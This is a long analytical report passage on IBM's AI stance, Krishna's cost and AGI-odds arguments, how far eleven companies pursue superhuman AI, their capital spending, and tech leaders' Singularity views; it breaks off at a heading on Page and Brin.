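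Some of this work makes AI cheaper to run. In *IBM CEO*, a November essay for *Fortune*, Krishna (2026) explains that AI agents read roughly 600 words for every one they write, and that most of this reading is repetition. IBM, its subsidiary Red Hat and Google helped to build free software that stores what a model has already read and sends each new request to the machine holding it. On IBM's own systems, 98 percent of the material was already in storage, and with some other improvements the same hardware did seven times as much work, which is nearly as good as making more chips. The leading laboratories probably gain little from this software, because every major supplier already discounts text that its models reread, which suggests that they have similar methods.

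IBM has also tried AI on hardware design, which belongs to the chip-technology part of Forethought's loop. In one test it ran 3,000 agents at once on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. On a task in quantum error correction, the open model achieved a 52-fold speed-up for $26. A leading proprietary model achieved a 204-fold speed-up for $299, about four times the improvement for more than eleven times the money. This isn't recursive self-improvement, because better hardware for quantum computers doesn't improve the chips the agents run on. But an AI company could do the same with AI chips, and IBM's result suggests that trying would cost little.

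Quantum computing is IBM's largest long-term bet, and Krishna told Masters of Scale that the company is investing $10 billion in it. He measures progress by the size of the molecules the machines can help simulate: five atoms in the summer of 2025, 300 by that winter, and about 12,000, part of a protein called trypsin, in April 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Arvind Krishna AMA at IBM Think 2026* (2026) describes a hybrid method for these simulations, in which a quantum computer handles pieces of the problem and ordinary computers assemble the results.

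Krishna expects commercial quantum computers in late 2028 or 2029 and, according to *IBM CEO expects quantum computing to have measurable earnings impact by 2028-29* (Sunil, 2026), expects them to affect profits in the same period. Consultants told him that early machines could create $400 billion to $700 billion of value a year, of which technology companies might keep 20 to 30 percent, or $80 billion to $210 billion across the industry. He calls quantum processors an addition to existing chips and does not present them as a route to AGI.

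### IBM's stated position

In January 2017, under Krishna's predecessor Ginni Rometty, IBM published principles for its AI work. According to these principles, AI is meant to augment human intelligence, people should remain in control, and AI systems will not realistically attain consciousness or independent agency. Krishna still holds this view. SiliconANGLE reports that at a conference in May 2026 he described AI as a powerful tool under human control and rejected the idea that it would become autonomous "in the consciousness sense".

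Good's loop would run just as fast if the machines in it were not conscious. Independent agency matters more, and the principles are now out of date on that point. AI agents work for hours without a person directing each step, and IBM ran 3,000 of them at once. They may still be under human control, but that control depends on how well people supervise them, which no statement of purpose can guarantee.

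Augmentation could also lead to the Singularity, since Vinge listed a close enough link between person and machine as one of the routes to it. Krishna wants AI to make a new employee perform like one with ten years' experience. That is far short of such a link, but further progress in the same direction would approach it. The principle is better understood as a promise that people will stay in charge than as an alternative to the Singularity. IBM made more specific promises when it joined the White House's voluntary commitments on AI safety in 2023.

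IBM's website has an explainer titled *What is the technological singularity?* (Mucci, 2024). Mucci calls the Singularity "purely theoretical" and says it belongs to science fiction for now, though he thinks it is worth contemplating so that people can steer AI well. He lists common doubts, including that computers may never truly understand anything, that chips produce too much heat, and that training takes too much energy. But he also lists deep learning, language processing and quantum computing, all of which IBM works on, as precursors of the Singularity.

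Mucci's article isn't company policy. Mucci is a staff writer, and the page advertises IBM's software for governing AI. The article is consistent with what IBM's executives say, except on quantum computing. Mucci suggests that quantum computers could exponentially increase computing power and take AI past its current limits, while Krishna claims only that they will solve certain problems that other chips can't.

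### Krishna's cost argument

In the interview with The Verge, Krishna argued that the companies trying to build AGI cannot earn back what they plan to spend. He put the cost of filling a one-gigawatt data centre at about $80 billion. Announced plans came to about 100 gigawatts, which would cost about $8 trillion. He said this would require about $800 billion of profit a year "just to pay for the interest", and that there was no way to get such a return. He also said the owners would have to use up the equipment within five years, then throw it away and replace it.

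Krishna's cost per gigawatt may be somewhat high. Morgan (2025), in *IBM's CEO Says GenAI Is Great For Enterprise*, had heard others put it at $50 billion, and wondered whether Krishna's figure included electricity over the life of the chips. At $50 billion per gigawatt, the total falls to $5 trillion.

The 100 gigawatts are a much weaker premise, because companies have only announced that capacity. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *IBM CEO warns there’s ‘no way’ hyperscalers like Google and Amazon will*, cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that all the world's data centres used about 55 gigawatts in 2025, of which AI took 14 percent, or under eight gigawatts. Goldman thought the total could reach 84 gigawatts by 2027. The largest companies were spending about $380 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, which at Krishna's price buys less than five gigawatts. At that rate, spending $8 trillion would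 take 21 years. Spending has been rising quickly, but companies can cancel later stages if the early ones lose money, so the full $8 trillion is not yet at risk.

Krishna's figure of $800 billion implies an interest rate of 10 percent. Large technology companies were borrowing at around 5 percent in late 2025, which would halve the figure. The $800 billion makes more sense as a profit target, because 10 percent is a more reasonable estimate of the return that all investors together would want, including shareholders, who take more risk than lenders.

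His figure also omits the cost of replacing the chips, which matters more than the interest rate. If all $8 trillion of equipment and buildings wore out in five years, the owners would have to set aside $1.6 trillion a year before paying any interest. Later in the same interview, though, Krishna said that buildings, power plants and networks would survive and that about half of the investment would still be useful. The table shows the equal annual payments, as on a mortgage, that would repay the money with interest over the life of the assets. In the mixed case, half of the investment is assumed to last five years and half twenty.

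| Total cost | What wears out | Payment at 5% | Payment at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8 trillion | Everything in 5 years | $1.85 trillion | $2.11 trillion |
| $8 trillion | Half in 5 years, half in 20 | $1.24 trillion | $1.52 trillion |
| $5 trillion | Half in 5 years, half in 20 | $0.78 trillion | $0.95 trillion |

Krishna's $800 billion is near the bottom of this range. If the companies built everything they have announced, at his price, they would need considerably more than that. The money has to come from the revenue left after they pay for staff and research.

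Whether AI could earn that much depends on what it can do. In June 2026 Krishna raised his estimates, telling Masters of Scale that 125 gigawatts would cost $8 trillion to $12 trillion and require close to a trillion dollars of profit, and therefore about $4 trillion of additional revenue in the best case. That revenue is roughly 3.5 percent of the world's annual output. It looks out of reach for chatbots and coding assistants as they were in 2025, but it would be a modest share for a technology that could do most intellectual work. Krishna's cost argument therefore depends on his view of AGI, since it assumes that AGI won't arrive in time to cover the costs.

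Krishna's own later essay weakens the description of all this as money spent "chasing AGI". He wrote in November that 2026 would be the first year in which the world spent more on running AI than on training it. A data centre that runs models for paying customers earns money even if AGI never comes. He also expects computing to become a thousand times cheaper, with a factor of ten each from better chips, new chip designs and better software. He thought that even a thirtyfold reduction, about the square root of that, would be enough within five years. Cheaper computing would let companies offer the same service with fewer data centres, but it would also make the chips they have already bought lose value faster. In the short run prices rose, and by June he was complaining that the hourly price of AI chips had doubled in six months.

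If Krishna is right and many investors lose their money, that wouldn't prevent a Singularity. He compares the spending to the fibre-optic cable that companies laid around 2000, much of which was sold for perhaps 30 cents on the dollar and later carried the modern internet. He doesn't think AI is a bubble, and he expects two or three of about ten competitors to make a lot of money. Bankrupt companies' chips would still work under new owners, though unlike cable they would be obsolete within a few years. A crash could slow AI for some time by making it hard to raise money for the next generation.

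### The odds of AGI

Krishna told The Verge that he gave "really low odds", between 0 and 1 percent, that currently known technologies would lead to AGI. He argued that LLMs are statistical and that AGI would probably require combining them with hard knowledge, the kind people have spent thousands of years discovering. Even then, he would say only "maybe" to reaching AGI. He expected the next breakthrough to come from universities.

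The results of 2026 are hard to reconcile with odds that low. METR measured a more than twentyfold increase in the time horizon of the best public models between March 2025 and November 2026, and Anthropic estimates that Claude already leads part of the company's AI research. These systems are still essentially LLMs, with more reinforcement learning and better tools, and they did not need a separate store of hard knowledge to achieve these results.

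Krishna could point to the remaining weaknesses, above all in choosing what research to do next and in designing useful evaluations. Progress in software also may not carry over to other intellectual work. Someone who doubted in 2025 that LLMs would lead to AGI could still doubt it now. But a doubter could still put the odds at 20 or 40 percent, while Krishna put them at 1 percent at most.

A short calculation shows how much he should have raised his estimate. A probability of 1 percent means odds of 1 to 99. Suppose that progress like that of 2026 was ten times as likely if current technology leads to AGI as if it doesn't. The odds become 10 to 99, or a probability of about 9 percent. If it was only three times as likely, the probability rises to about 3 percent. The factor of ten is a guess, and a committed sceptic might choose a smaller one, but it is hard to argue that the year's results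 should count for nothing. No evidence could change an estimate of exactly 0 percent, which is a good reason not to hold one.

The meaning of Krishna's forecast depends on what "known technologies" includes. Developers now connect LLMs to search engines, calculators, code interpreters and proof checkers, which supply some of the deterministic part he thought was missing. If such combinations count as new technology, AGI could arrive through them and his forecast would still be correct. The forecast would then have little bearing on how soon AGI comes, since the laboratories can use whatever works.

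Krishna does not appear to have revised the figure. He repeated the cost argument in June 2026 without giving odds. His *Fortune* essay is about controlling costs and doesn't mention AGI. EconoTimes' *IBM CEO Says Open-Weight Models Could Handle 80% of All Tokens*, which reports an interview he gave to the Indian broadcaster NDTV in November, contains no new estimate either. Interviewers may not have asked for one. Early in the year, writing in CRN Asia for companies that resell IBM's products, he did predict that AI would "surpass today's boldest expectations" within a decade and bring a tenfold rise in productivity. The boldest expectations of early 2026 included superintelligence, so he can't have meant this literally if he still believed his odds.

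### Experience or self-interest

Morgan offers two explanations for Krishna's scepticism. It may be sour grapes, because Nvidia rather than IBM became the main supplier of AI hardware, or Krishna may be "the adult in the room", with long experience of business customers.

IBM's experience would encourage caution. The company won a famous contest with Watson, then found that the win counted for little in hospitals. Krishna has seen AI save money inside IBM, but slowly. He says that the company probably spent more than it saved for the first six months to a year, and that its software developers became about 40 percent more productive over two years. Anthropic's research staff put their own gain at about fourfold. If IBM is the more typical company, revenue from AI will grow more slowly than the laboratories hope. IBM's experience is good evidence of how quickly businesses adopt AI, but much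 weaker evidence of what AI will be able to do, because a hospital can be slow to use a system that is improving very fast.

There is also a strong case that Krishna's position is self-interested. IBM would benefit if models became interchangeable, as he predicts they will, because customers would then pay for the software that chooses among them. He told NDTV that open-weight models could process 80 percent of all tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, within three to five years. A note above his *Fortune* essay discloses that IBM sells the kind of software he recommends there.

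Other companies' spending on AI hardware has hurt IBM directly. In July 2026, IBM reported that customers had moved money to servers, storage and memory in the last weeks of June, and that many large deals had failed to close on time. Quarterly revenue grew by only 1 percent and the shares fell by 25 percent, according to IANS's *IBM CEO admits AI infrastructure spending hit harder than expected* (2026). A week later, Colombo's *IBM CEO addresses Wall Street tech panic after delayed enterprise software deals* (2026) reported that, according to Krishna, a third of the delayed deals had come back. Krishna gave his odds of AGI seven months before this setback, so the setback can't explain them, though IBM already had the same interest in where customers spent their money.

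Krishna would say nearly the same things under either explanation, because a chief executive selling IBM's products and an honest one drawing on its history would both want customers to be enthusiastic about AI and sceptical about expensive frontier models. His statements against the company's interest are more informative. He admits that IBM missed the move to public cloud computing, and he reports in his essay that the proprietary model beat the open one by 204 to 52. He seems to be candid about products he has tested. But he has less basis for his odds of AGI, because IBM's sales record and tests give him little evidence about what larger models will do.

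## How far companies pursue superhuman AI

IBM has no plan to cause a Singularity, though its research may contribute to one. Several of its competitors say they want to build AI far more intelligent than people. Here, pursuing superhuman AI means working deliberately towards AGI, superintelligence or recursive self-improvement, rather than doing work that happens to help others get there. Outsiders find it hard to tell which companies are doing this, because the same models and data centres also serve ordinary customers, and because companies can gain from either exaggerating their aims or playing them down.

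### Early surveys of AGI projects

Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, tried to list every AGI project in the world for *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017). He went through 11 earlier technical surveys, eight years of the field's journal, seven years of its conference proceedings and two online lists, then ran keyword searches. He found 45 projects in 30 countries.

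For their *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020) also searched Crunchbase, a directory of start-ups, and GitHub, where programmers share code. They found 72 projects, but most of the increase over the 2017 count came from better searching. When they recounted 2017 with the new methods, they found at least 70, so the number of projects had hardly grown in three years.

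Companies ran 45 of the 72 projects, at least in part. Thirty-eight projects said they wanted to benefit humanity, 26 wanted to advance knowledge, and some gave both goals. Only three said they wanted to make a profit, and three of the companies explicitly rejected that goal. Fitzgerald and her co-authors counted only what projects said about themselves and suspected that more of the companies wanted to make a profit.

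Most of the projects were tiny. Thirty had about five full-time staff or fewer. Only four counted as large, with about 50 or more: OpenAI, DeepMind and two brain-simulation projects in Lausanne, both started by Henry Markram, who criticized IBM's cat-scale simulation.

The survey excluded projects that worked only on deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, unless they said they were trying to build AGI. There were too many to list, and experts disagreed about whether deep learning could lead to AGI. The rule was sensible, but it made the list a poor guide to where progress would come from, because deep learning soon came to dominate AI. Fitzgerald and colleagues left out Google Brain as not focused enough on AGI, although its researchers had helped to invent the transformer, the network design behind today's LLMs. They also left out IBM's TrueNorth work because it produced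 hardware related to AGI rather than AGI itself.

The field has changed greatly since 2020. Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek did not exist then, and nearly all the leading laboratories now rely on deep learning, which the survey mostly set aside. Many projects in 2020 shared staff or parent organisations, and the survey described a community that was at least partly working together. By contrast, Zuckerberg wrote in Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone* that AI is probably the most competitive industry in history.

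### Four signs and four roles

Four signs together make a reasonable test of how far a company is pursuing superhuman AI: it states the aim, commits money and computing power to it, has a unit organised for the purpose, and does research on automating AI research. Each sign can mislead on its own, so a stated aim needs checking against the other evidence.

Companies may overstate their aims because large promises attract money. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues that AGI's promoters place the payoff so far in the future, and define it so loosely, that nobody can prove them wrong while investors keep paying. He also questions whether AGI is feasible, which was easier to do before the results of 2026, but his point about incentives doesn't depend on the answer.

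Companies' definitions of AGI are loose. Fletcher and Khan compare OpenAI's, which requires AI to outperform people at most economically valuable work, with Google's, which requires it only to match them at most cognitive tasks. They also cite leaked documents in which Microsoft and OpenAI tied AGI to $100 billion in profits, so pursuing AGI under that definition means pursuing profit.

A company can also understate its aims. Anthropic trains frontier models and has published some of the most advanced work on getting AI to do AI research, but it describes its mission as helping the world get safely through the transition to transformative AI, which sounds like the work of a research institute.

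A company's spending is easier to check than its intentions, but harder to interpret. Amazon expects to spend more on buildings and equipment in 2026 than any other technology company, but the investor Charles Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, counted no mentions of superintelligence in its latest results. DeepSeek, by contrast, reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, cost about $5.6 million at chip rental prices, and V3 was close to the best American models of the time. The figure excludes all earlier experiments, but it shows that a small budget isn't proof that a company's aims are modest.

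A unit's name is weak evidence of how far a company is pursuing superhuman AI. Zuckerberg created Meta Superintelligence Labs in June 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported that it took in all of Meta's AI businesses and projects, so many of its staff work on products. Amazon's AGI organisation builds the models that Amazon sells to ordinary businesses.

Research on automating AI research is the strongest of the four signs that a company is pursuing superhuman AI, because few customers need it. But laboratories test whether their models can do such research partly to find out how dangerous the models are, and any software company that buys a coding agent automates some of its own programming. The research counts as pursuing superhuman AI only if the company wants the resulting systems to build their successors.

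Some companies aim at superintelligence, some build general models for customers, some supply inputs such as chips and data centres, and some just use AI. Many do more than one of these. Google does all four, while Nvidia is mainly a supplier and IBM is mainly a user that also trains small models.

### Eleven companies compared

In the table, "aims" means a company aims to develop AGI or superintelligence, "builds" means it trains general models for customers, and "supplies" means it provides chips or data centres to others. All eleven companies also use AI in their own work. Dollar figures are expected capital spending for 2026 unless otherwise noted.

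| Company | Roles | Stated aim | Money and computing | Unit | Automating AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Aims, builds | AGI, then superintelligence | Very large, mostly rented | Whole company | Declared goal, with someone hired to lead it |
| Anthropic | Aims, builds | Safe transition to transformative AI | About $895 billion in future commitments | Whole company | Extensive, with published results |
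| Google DeepMind | Aims, builds, supplies (through Google) | AGI | $195–205 billion (all of Google) | The laboratory | Gemini has sped up its own training |
| Meta | Aims, builds | Personal superintelligence | $135–145 billion | Superintelligence Labs, which also makes products | Plans to set aside computing for it |
| Microsoft | Aims, builds, supplies | Humanist superintelligence | About $170 billion | Superintelligence Team | No declared programme |
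| SpaceXAI | Aims, builds | AGI that helps to understand the universe | Large data centres of its own | Whole AI business | Little published |
| Amazon | Builds, supplies | Serving cloud customers | About $220 billion | AGI organisation | Little published |
| Nvidia | Supplies, builds | Faster computing | Sells chips and invests in laboratories | None | AI tools for chip design |
| IBM | Builds small models | Augmenting people | Small | None | None, though agents have worked on quantum hardware |
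| Alibaba | Aims, builds, supplies | Superintelligence | About $53 billion over three years | Qwen model team | Last stage of its plan |
| DeepSeek | Aims, builds | AGI | Small | Whole company | Little published |

OpenAI is the clearest case of a large laboratory pursuing superhuman AI. It wrote in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) that its systems seemed closer to 80 percent of the way to an AI researcher than to 20 percent. Altman had said nine days earlier that OpenAI wanted a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. Axios reports that in 2026 Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines Lab, which she had co-founded, to lead OpenAI's work on recursive self-improvement.

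OpenAI's forecasts have so far been too cautious. In November 2025 it expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028. By August 2026 it was telling officials in Washington that its Astra model had solved or substantially advanced ten long-standing problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science.

Google DeepMind has a small working example of self-improvement. In May 2025 it described AlphaEvolve, a system in which Gemini models propose changes to a program, a computer tests them, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round. AlphaEvolve found a faster way to do one of the calculations used to train Gemini, which cut the training time by about 1 percent. A Gemini model had therefore sped up the training of its successors, as in Good's loop, though the gain was tiny and people had chosen the problem.

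Alibaba's stated aim is as ambitious as any American company's. In September 2025 its chief executive, Eddie Wu, told the company's annual cloud conference that AGI was only a starting point and superintelligence was the final goal. He described three stages in which AI learns from people, then acts on their behalf, and finally improves itself and surpasses them. Alibaba's budget is much smaller, though. The 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) it had planned to spend over three years is less than Amazon spent between July and September 2026. DeepSeek calls AGI its ultimate goal in its technical report on V3 but has said little about how it would reach it.

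Amazon and SpaceXAI are the hardest to classify. Amazon supplies computing to Anthropic and has invested billions of dollars in it, so it would profit from progress towards superintelligence even if it did not pursue that goal itself. SpaceXAI's aim comes from Musk, who said when he launched xAI in 2023 that it would build a good AGI to understand the universe. The company trains frontier models, but it has published much less than Anthropic about how far its models help to build their successors.

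### Microsoft's and Meta's versions of superintelligence

Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, started late because of a contract between the two companies. Fortune (2025) reported that the agreement barred Microsoft from pursuing AGI itself and limited how much computation it could use to train a model. They renegotiated in the autumn of 2025. In November Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now runs Microsoft AI, announced a team to work on "humanist superintelligence".

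In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) defines humanist superintelligence as very advanced AI that always serves people. He wants systems that solve particular problems, mostly within one field, and have real limits on their autonomy, because nobody he has met can explain how to control a system designed to keep getting more intelligent than its makers. Such a system would need to be contained again after every improvement. A set of specialist systems ought to be easier to control.

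Suleyman wants superintelligence that is far better than people in a particular field but can't design its own successor, and his best example is medicine. Microsoft built a system that correctly diagnosed 85 percent of the difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, against about 20 percent for doctors. The comparison is a little unfair, since the doctors had to work without colleagues, textbooks or search engines, but a system like this could still far surpass doctors at diagnosis without being able to design its own successor.

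Microsoft's other plans fit the definition less well. Suleyman also wants everyone to have an AI companion that helps them learn, act and get things done, which is a very broad role. In June 2026 his group released seven models for reasoning, coding, speech and images. According to eWeek's *Microsoft AI CEO*, he described these abilities as the building blocks of superintelligence. AI also needs reasoning and coding to do AI research.

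Microsoft does not expect development to slow down either. Suleyman (2026), in *Building a hill-climbing machine*, predicts that the computation used to train frontier models will grow a thousandfold in three years, or tenfold a year. According to Microsoft AI's *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026), the transcript of a conference speech, it grew a trillionfold over the previous 15 years, or about 6.3-fold a year. Microsoft therefore expects the main input to AGI to grow faster than before, although it rejects the idea of a race to AGI.

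*Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that Microsoft would put human control ahead of maximum capability. In an interview for the article, Suleyman said that accelerating at all costs would be "a crazy suicide mission". Microsoft's choice could leave it behind its competitors, since Suleyman concedes that less safe kinds of superintelligence might develop faster. Vinge expected competition to favour dangerous machines for a similar reason. Suleyman proposes that companies and governments coordinate, but he doesn't say what Microsoft would do if that failed.

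Suleyman mainly fears what a superintelligence might do, but Meta's "personal superintelligence" responds to Zuckerberg's main fear, that too few people will have one. In Meta's July 2025 letter *Personal Superintelligence*, he contrasted his plan with that of unnamed competitors who wanted to automate all valuable work and leave people living on the proceeds. His 2026 essay describes an agent that knows its user's goals and works on them day and night. Meta would give everyone a free version and auction extra computing power.

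So far, the products differ. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Zuckerberg’s vision for an AI assistant is far more intimate than ChatGPT*, notes that the agents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic mostly do office work, while Zuckerberg describes his agent watching him exercise and planning recipes for him to bake with his daughter. But an agent that could do everything he promises, including months-long research, would have to be at least as general as anything the other laboratories are building.

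Zuckerberg bases his argument for safety on a balance of power. He argues that one person with a superintelligent lawyer could win bad cases, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are now. He applies the same reasoning to cybersecurity and business. PPC Land points out that he leaves out the case where everybody has some access but some people have far more. An auction for computing power could easily produce that case, since rich users and companies can bid more.

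The two plans differ most over recursive self-improvement. Suleyman treats it as a reason for limits. Zuckerberg thinks that once AI can improve itself, any laboratory that doesn't devote substantial computing power to this will fall behind, so Meta must devote some. He would keep people in charge by giving the "significant majority" of computing power to people's own goals.

That may not be enough. Zuckerberg himself says a self-improving system might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence from the same electricity. If it ran on 10 percent of the world's computing power, it would have the equivalent of 10 × 100 = 1,000 units, against 90 for everyone else, or about 11 times as much. With only 1 percent, it would still roughly match everyone else, at 100 units against 99. People would stay ahead only if the improvements reached their own agents quickly, or if several systems improved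 at about the same time and kept each other in check. Zuckerberg hopes for the second, but admits that nobody can count on those systems being benevolent.

He also writes that an AI engaged in recursive self-improvement is by definition advancing its own goals, and that this is not harmful in itself as long as people keep the balance of power. The definition is doubtful, because a system could improve itself to carry out somebody's instructions, but it shows how far Meta is prepared to go. Meta's plan includes an intelligence explosion, whereas Microsoft's "humanist superintelligence" would be an alternative to one if the company kept to its definition of the term.

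### What the companies spend

Charles Fitzgerald calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent over $210 billion on buildings and equipment between July and September 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. The companies expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in the whole year, and he thinks they will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027. These four companies account for much of the spending that Krishna doubts can ever pay for itself.

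Three of the four now spend more than they take in. Wang (2026) reports their free cash flow, the money left after running costs and capital spending, in *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*, an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai.

| Company | Capital spending, July–September 2026 | Expected for 2026 | Free cash flow, July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | About $220 billion | −$33.5 billion |
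| Google | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | About $170 billion | +$18.6 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $135–145 billion | −$2.1 billion |

These figures don't measure how badly each company wants superintelligence. Microsoft spent less than it had planned because suppliers delivered late. A $5.2 billion European fine reduced Google's cash flow, as did the inventory of AI chips it was preparing to sell to others.

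Customer demand explains much of the spending. Compared with a year earlier, cloud revenue grew by 39 percent at Amazon, 48 percent at Microsoft and 103 percent at Google. Microsoft had $677 billion of business under contract but not yet delivered. A company with orders like these would build data centres even if it had no interest in AGI. Meta has no comparable cloud business. Wang reports that Meta's return on AI comes mainly from more effective advertising, while its work on future models and superintelligence still costs money without bringing in matching income. Meta's spending is therefore somewhat better evidence than Amazon's that a company is pursuing superhuman AI, although Amazon spends far more.

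Future commitments are larger still. As of the end of September, Google had committed to buy $924 billion of equipment, energy and other supplies, and had another $152 billion in leases that had not started and similar obligations. *Fortune* reported that Anthropic's November 2026 securities filing disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter level of $17 billion. The two companies' totals can't simply be added, because Anthropic rents computing from Google and both totals probably include some of the same chips.

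None of these companies publishes the share of its spending that goes towards AGI, so outsiders can only estimate it roughly. Krishna said the world would spend more on running AI than on training it in 2026, which suggests that training takes less than half. For the four companies in the table, half would be about $365 billion, and the true figure is probably well below that, since Amazon's total also includes warehouses. The share can be much higher at a laboratory. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, including about $5 billion, or roughly 70 percent, on research and training.

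To judge how far a company pursues superhuman AI, the share of its computing that goes to research on its next models, including research done by AI agents, would be more useful than even a published split between training and running models. A laboratory trains a new model both to sell it and to get closer to AGI, and there is no sensible way to divide one training run between the two purposes. Running models can also be part of that pursuit if the models are doing AI research.

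### Companies founded to automate AI research

A few new companies are much easier to classify because they have hardly any other business. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left in August 2026 with several other leading researchers to start Discovery Loop. Axios reports that it aims to speed up, and eventually automate, research in machine learning and other sciences. It plans to use its automated research system first to improve its own AI designs. Khosla Ventures and Radical Ventures led the funding, and Google is providing money and computing power.

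Richard Socher's Recursive Superintelligence has raised hundreds of millions of dollars to build AI that improves itself. Socher also appears in the 2020 survey, as chief scientist of the software company Salesforce. Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum knew he hoped to build AGI, but they left out Salesforce's Einstein project because they found no sign that it was working on AGI. Six years later, investors are funding him to pursue superintelligence directly, a strong sign that the aim has become respectable.

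The similarly named Ricursive Intelligence, which two former Google researchers founded in 2025, works on the chip part of Good's loop. It uses AI to design chips, on the theory that better chips will lead to better AI, which can then design even better chips.

These companies clearly meet three of the four signs, but they are short of computing power. Google's capital spending came to about $560 million a day in the third quarter, so a start-up that has raised hundreds of millions of dollars has roughly what Google spends in a day. If progress depends mainly on large experiments, the new companies will need a rich partner, as Discovery Loop already does. If automated researchers can find big improvements with small experiments, the shortage will matter much less, but the large laboratories could copy the method and run it on far more chips. Google could benefit in either case because it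 has a stake in Discovery Loop.

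## Founders and chief executives who hold Singularity views

A few people set the aims of these companies, and several of them talk about the Singularity in public. Journalists often report that such a person "believes in the Singularity", a phrase that conflates four attitudes. A person may expect a Singularity, want one because they think it would be good, fear one because they think there is a serious chance it would be terrible, or work towards one whatever they forecast or hope.

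One person can hold several of these attitudes. Someone who gives superintelligence an 80 percent chance of ending disease and a 20 percent chance of ending humanity can sensibly both want it and fear it. Someone who fears it may also build it, hoping to be more careful than a rival. In May 2023 Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Demis Hassabis and his DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg all signed a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, and all four kept working on AI.

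*Singularity Institute and Google* (mathbabe, 2013), a blog post by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, treated Ray Kurzweil, Vernor Vinge and Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute, as if they shared an ideology. A reader replied that each would refuse to endorse what the others had said. In the reader's account, Kurzweil thought the Singularity was inevitable, predictable and good. Muehlhauser thought it was probable but could be a disaster, so somebody had to make sure it went well. Vinge thought it was probable but too unpredictable to be worth steering. This is a little unfair to Vinge, who did suggest ways to steer it, but the reader was right that the three men held very different views of the Singularity they all expected.

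The table shows each person's position, based on their latest clear statements. The entries describe what people have said and done rather than what they privately think, because an executive who is raising money has a reason to say that superintelligence is near, and talk of danger can make a product sound powerful.

| Person | Expects it | Wants it | Fears it | Works towards it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
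| Larry Page | Probably | Yes, by other people's accounts | No sign of it | Yes, until he left management in 2019 |
| Sergey Brin | Expects AGI soon (2025) | Yes | Little sign of it | Yes |
| Demis Hassabis | Yes (2026) | Yes, with care | Yes | Yes |
| Shane Legg | Yes (since about 2009) | Not clear | Yes, strongly | Yes |
| Sam Altman | Yes | Yes | Yes, more in December 2026 than in July | Yes |
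| Elon Musk | Says it has begun (2026) | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
| Masayoshi Son | Yes (since about 2017) | Yes, strongly | Little sign of it | Pays for it |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Expects superintelligence (2025) | Yes, if everyone has one | Fears that few will have it | Yes |
| Dario Amodei | Yes, under another name | Yes, with conditions | Yes | Yes |
| Gordon Moore | No (2008) | Not clear | No | No |
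| Paul Allen | Not this century (2011) | Not clear | No | Funded AI research |
| Bill Joy | Thought it possible by 2030 (2000) | No | Yes | No |

### The early network

Several of these people met through a small group of enthusiasts in California. In 2006 Kurzweil, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Peter Thiel started the Singularity Summit, an annual conference that the Singularity Institute ran until 2012. Thiel, who had co-founded PayPal and was the first outside investor in Facebook, was one of the institute's main supporters and gave it more than $1 million over the years.

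At the 2009 summit, Thiel said his greatest worry was that the Singularity would take too long to arrive, because he thought rich countries needed much faster technical progress to keep their economies growing. He has since become less hopeful. In 2025 he told *The New York Times* that AI was probably about as important as the internet had been in the late 1990s, which is far short of a Singularity.

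Speaking at the summit is poor evidence that someone held a Singularity view. The first summit included Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist who doubted Kurzweil's forecasts, and Bill McKibben, an environmental writer who opposed human enhancement. Dharmendra Modha of IBM spoke in 2008, the year before he announced his cat-scale brain simulation, and David Ferrucci, who led IBM's Watson team, spoke in 2011. The 2011 programme also included Ken Jennings, one of the two champions Watson had just beaten on *Jeopardy!*. Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, spoke in 2007 and 2012.

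The 2010 summit in San Francisco had the largest consequences. Hassabis and Legg, who were starting DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman, both gave talks there, partly because they hoped to meet Thiel. Hassabis spoke with him briefly at a party. He had been a chess prodigy and knew that Thiel played, so he talked about why chess is such a good game instead of pitching his company. He credited the tension between the bishop and the knight, which are worth about the same but move in completely different ways. Thiel invited the founders back to pitch DeepMind and became one of its first investors.

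Singularity University was a separate and much more optimistic organisation. Kurzweil and Peter Diamandis, who created the X Prize competitions, announced it in 2009. It began as a nonprofit on a NASA site in California and offered a ten-week summer course on using new technology against problems such as disease and poverty. It has never been an accredited university. Google, an early sponsor, at one point gave it $1.5 million a year but later stopped. It became a company in 2013 and now mostly sells courses to executives.

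People confused the Singularity Institute with Singularity University from the start. mathbabe wrote that Google's founders had a "serious relationship" with the institute, but the ties that the press had reported were mainly to the university. The difference matters because the institute spent its money on warning that superintelligence might kill everyone, whereas the university taught business people to take advantage of exponential trends. Nokia, Autodesk and Genentech also sponsored the university, and nobody takes this as a sign that their managers expected an intelligence explosion. The names became less confusing after the university bought the Singularity Summit in late 2012 and the institute changed its name.

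### Larry Page and Sergey Brin

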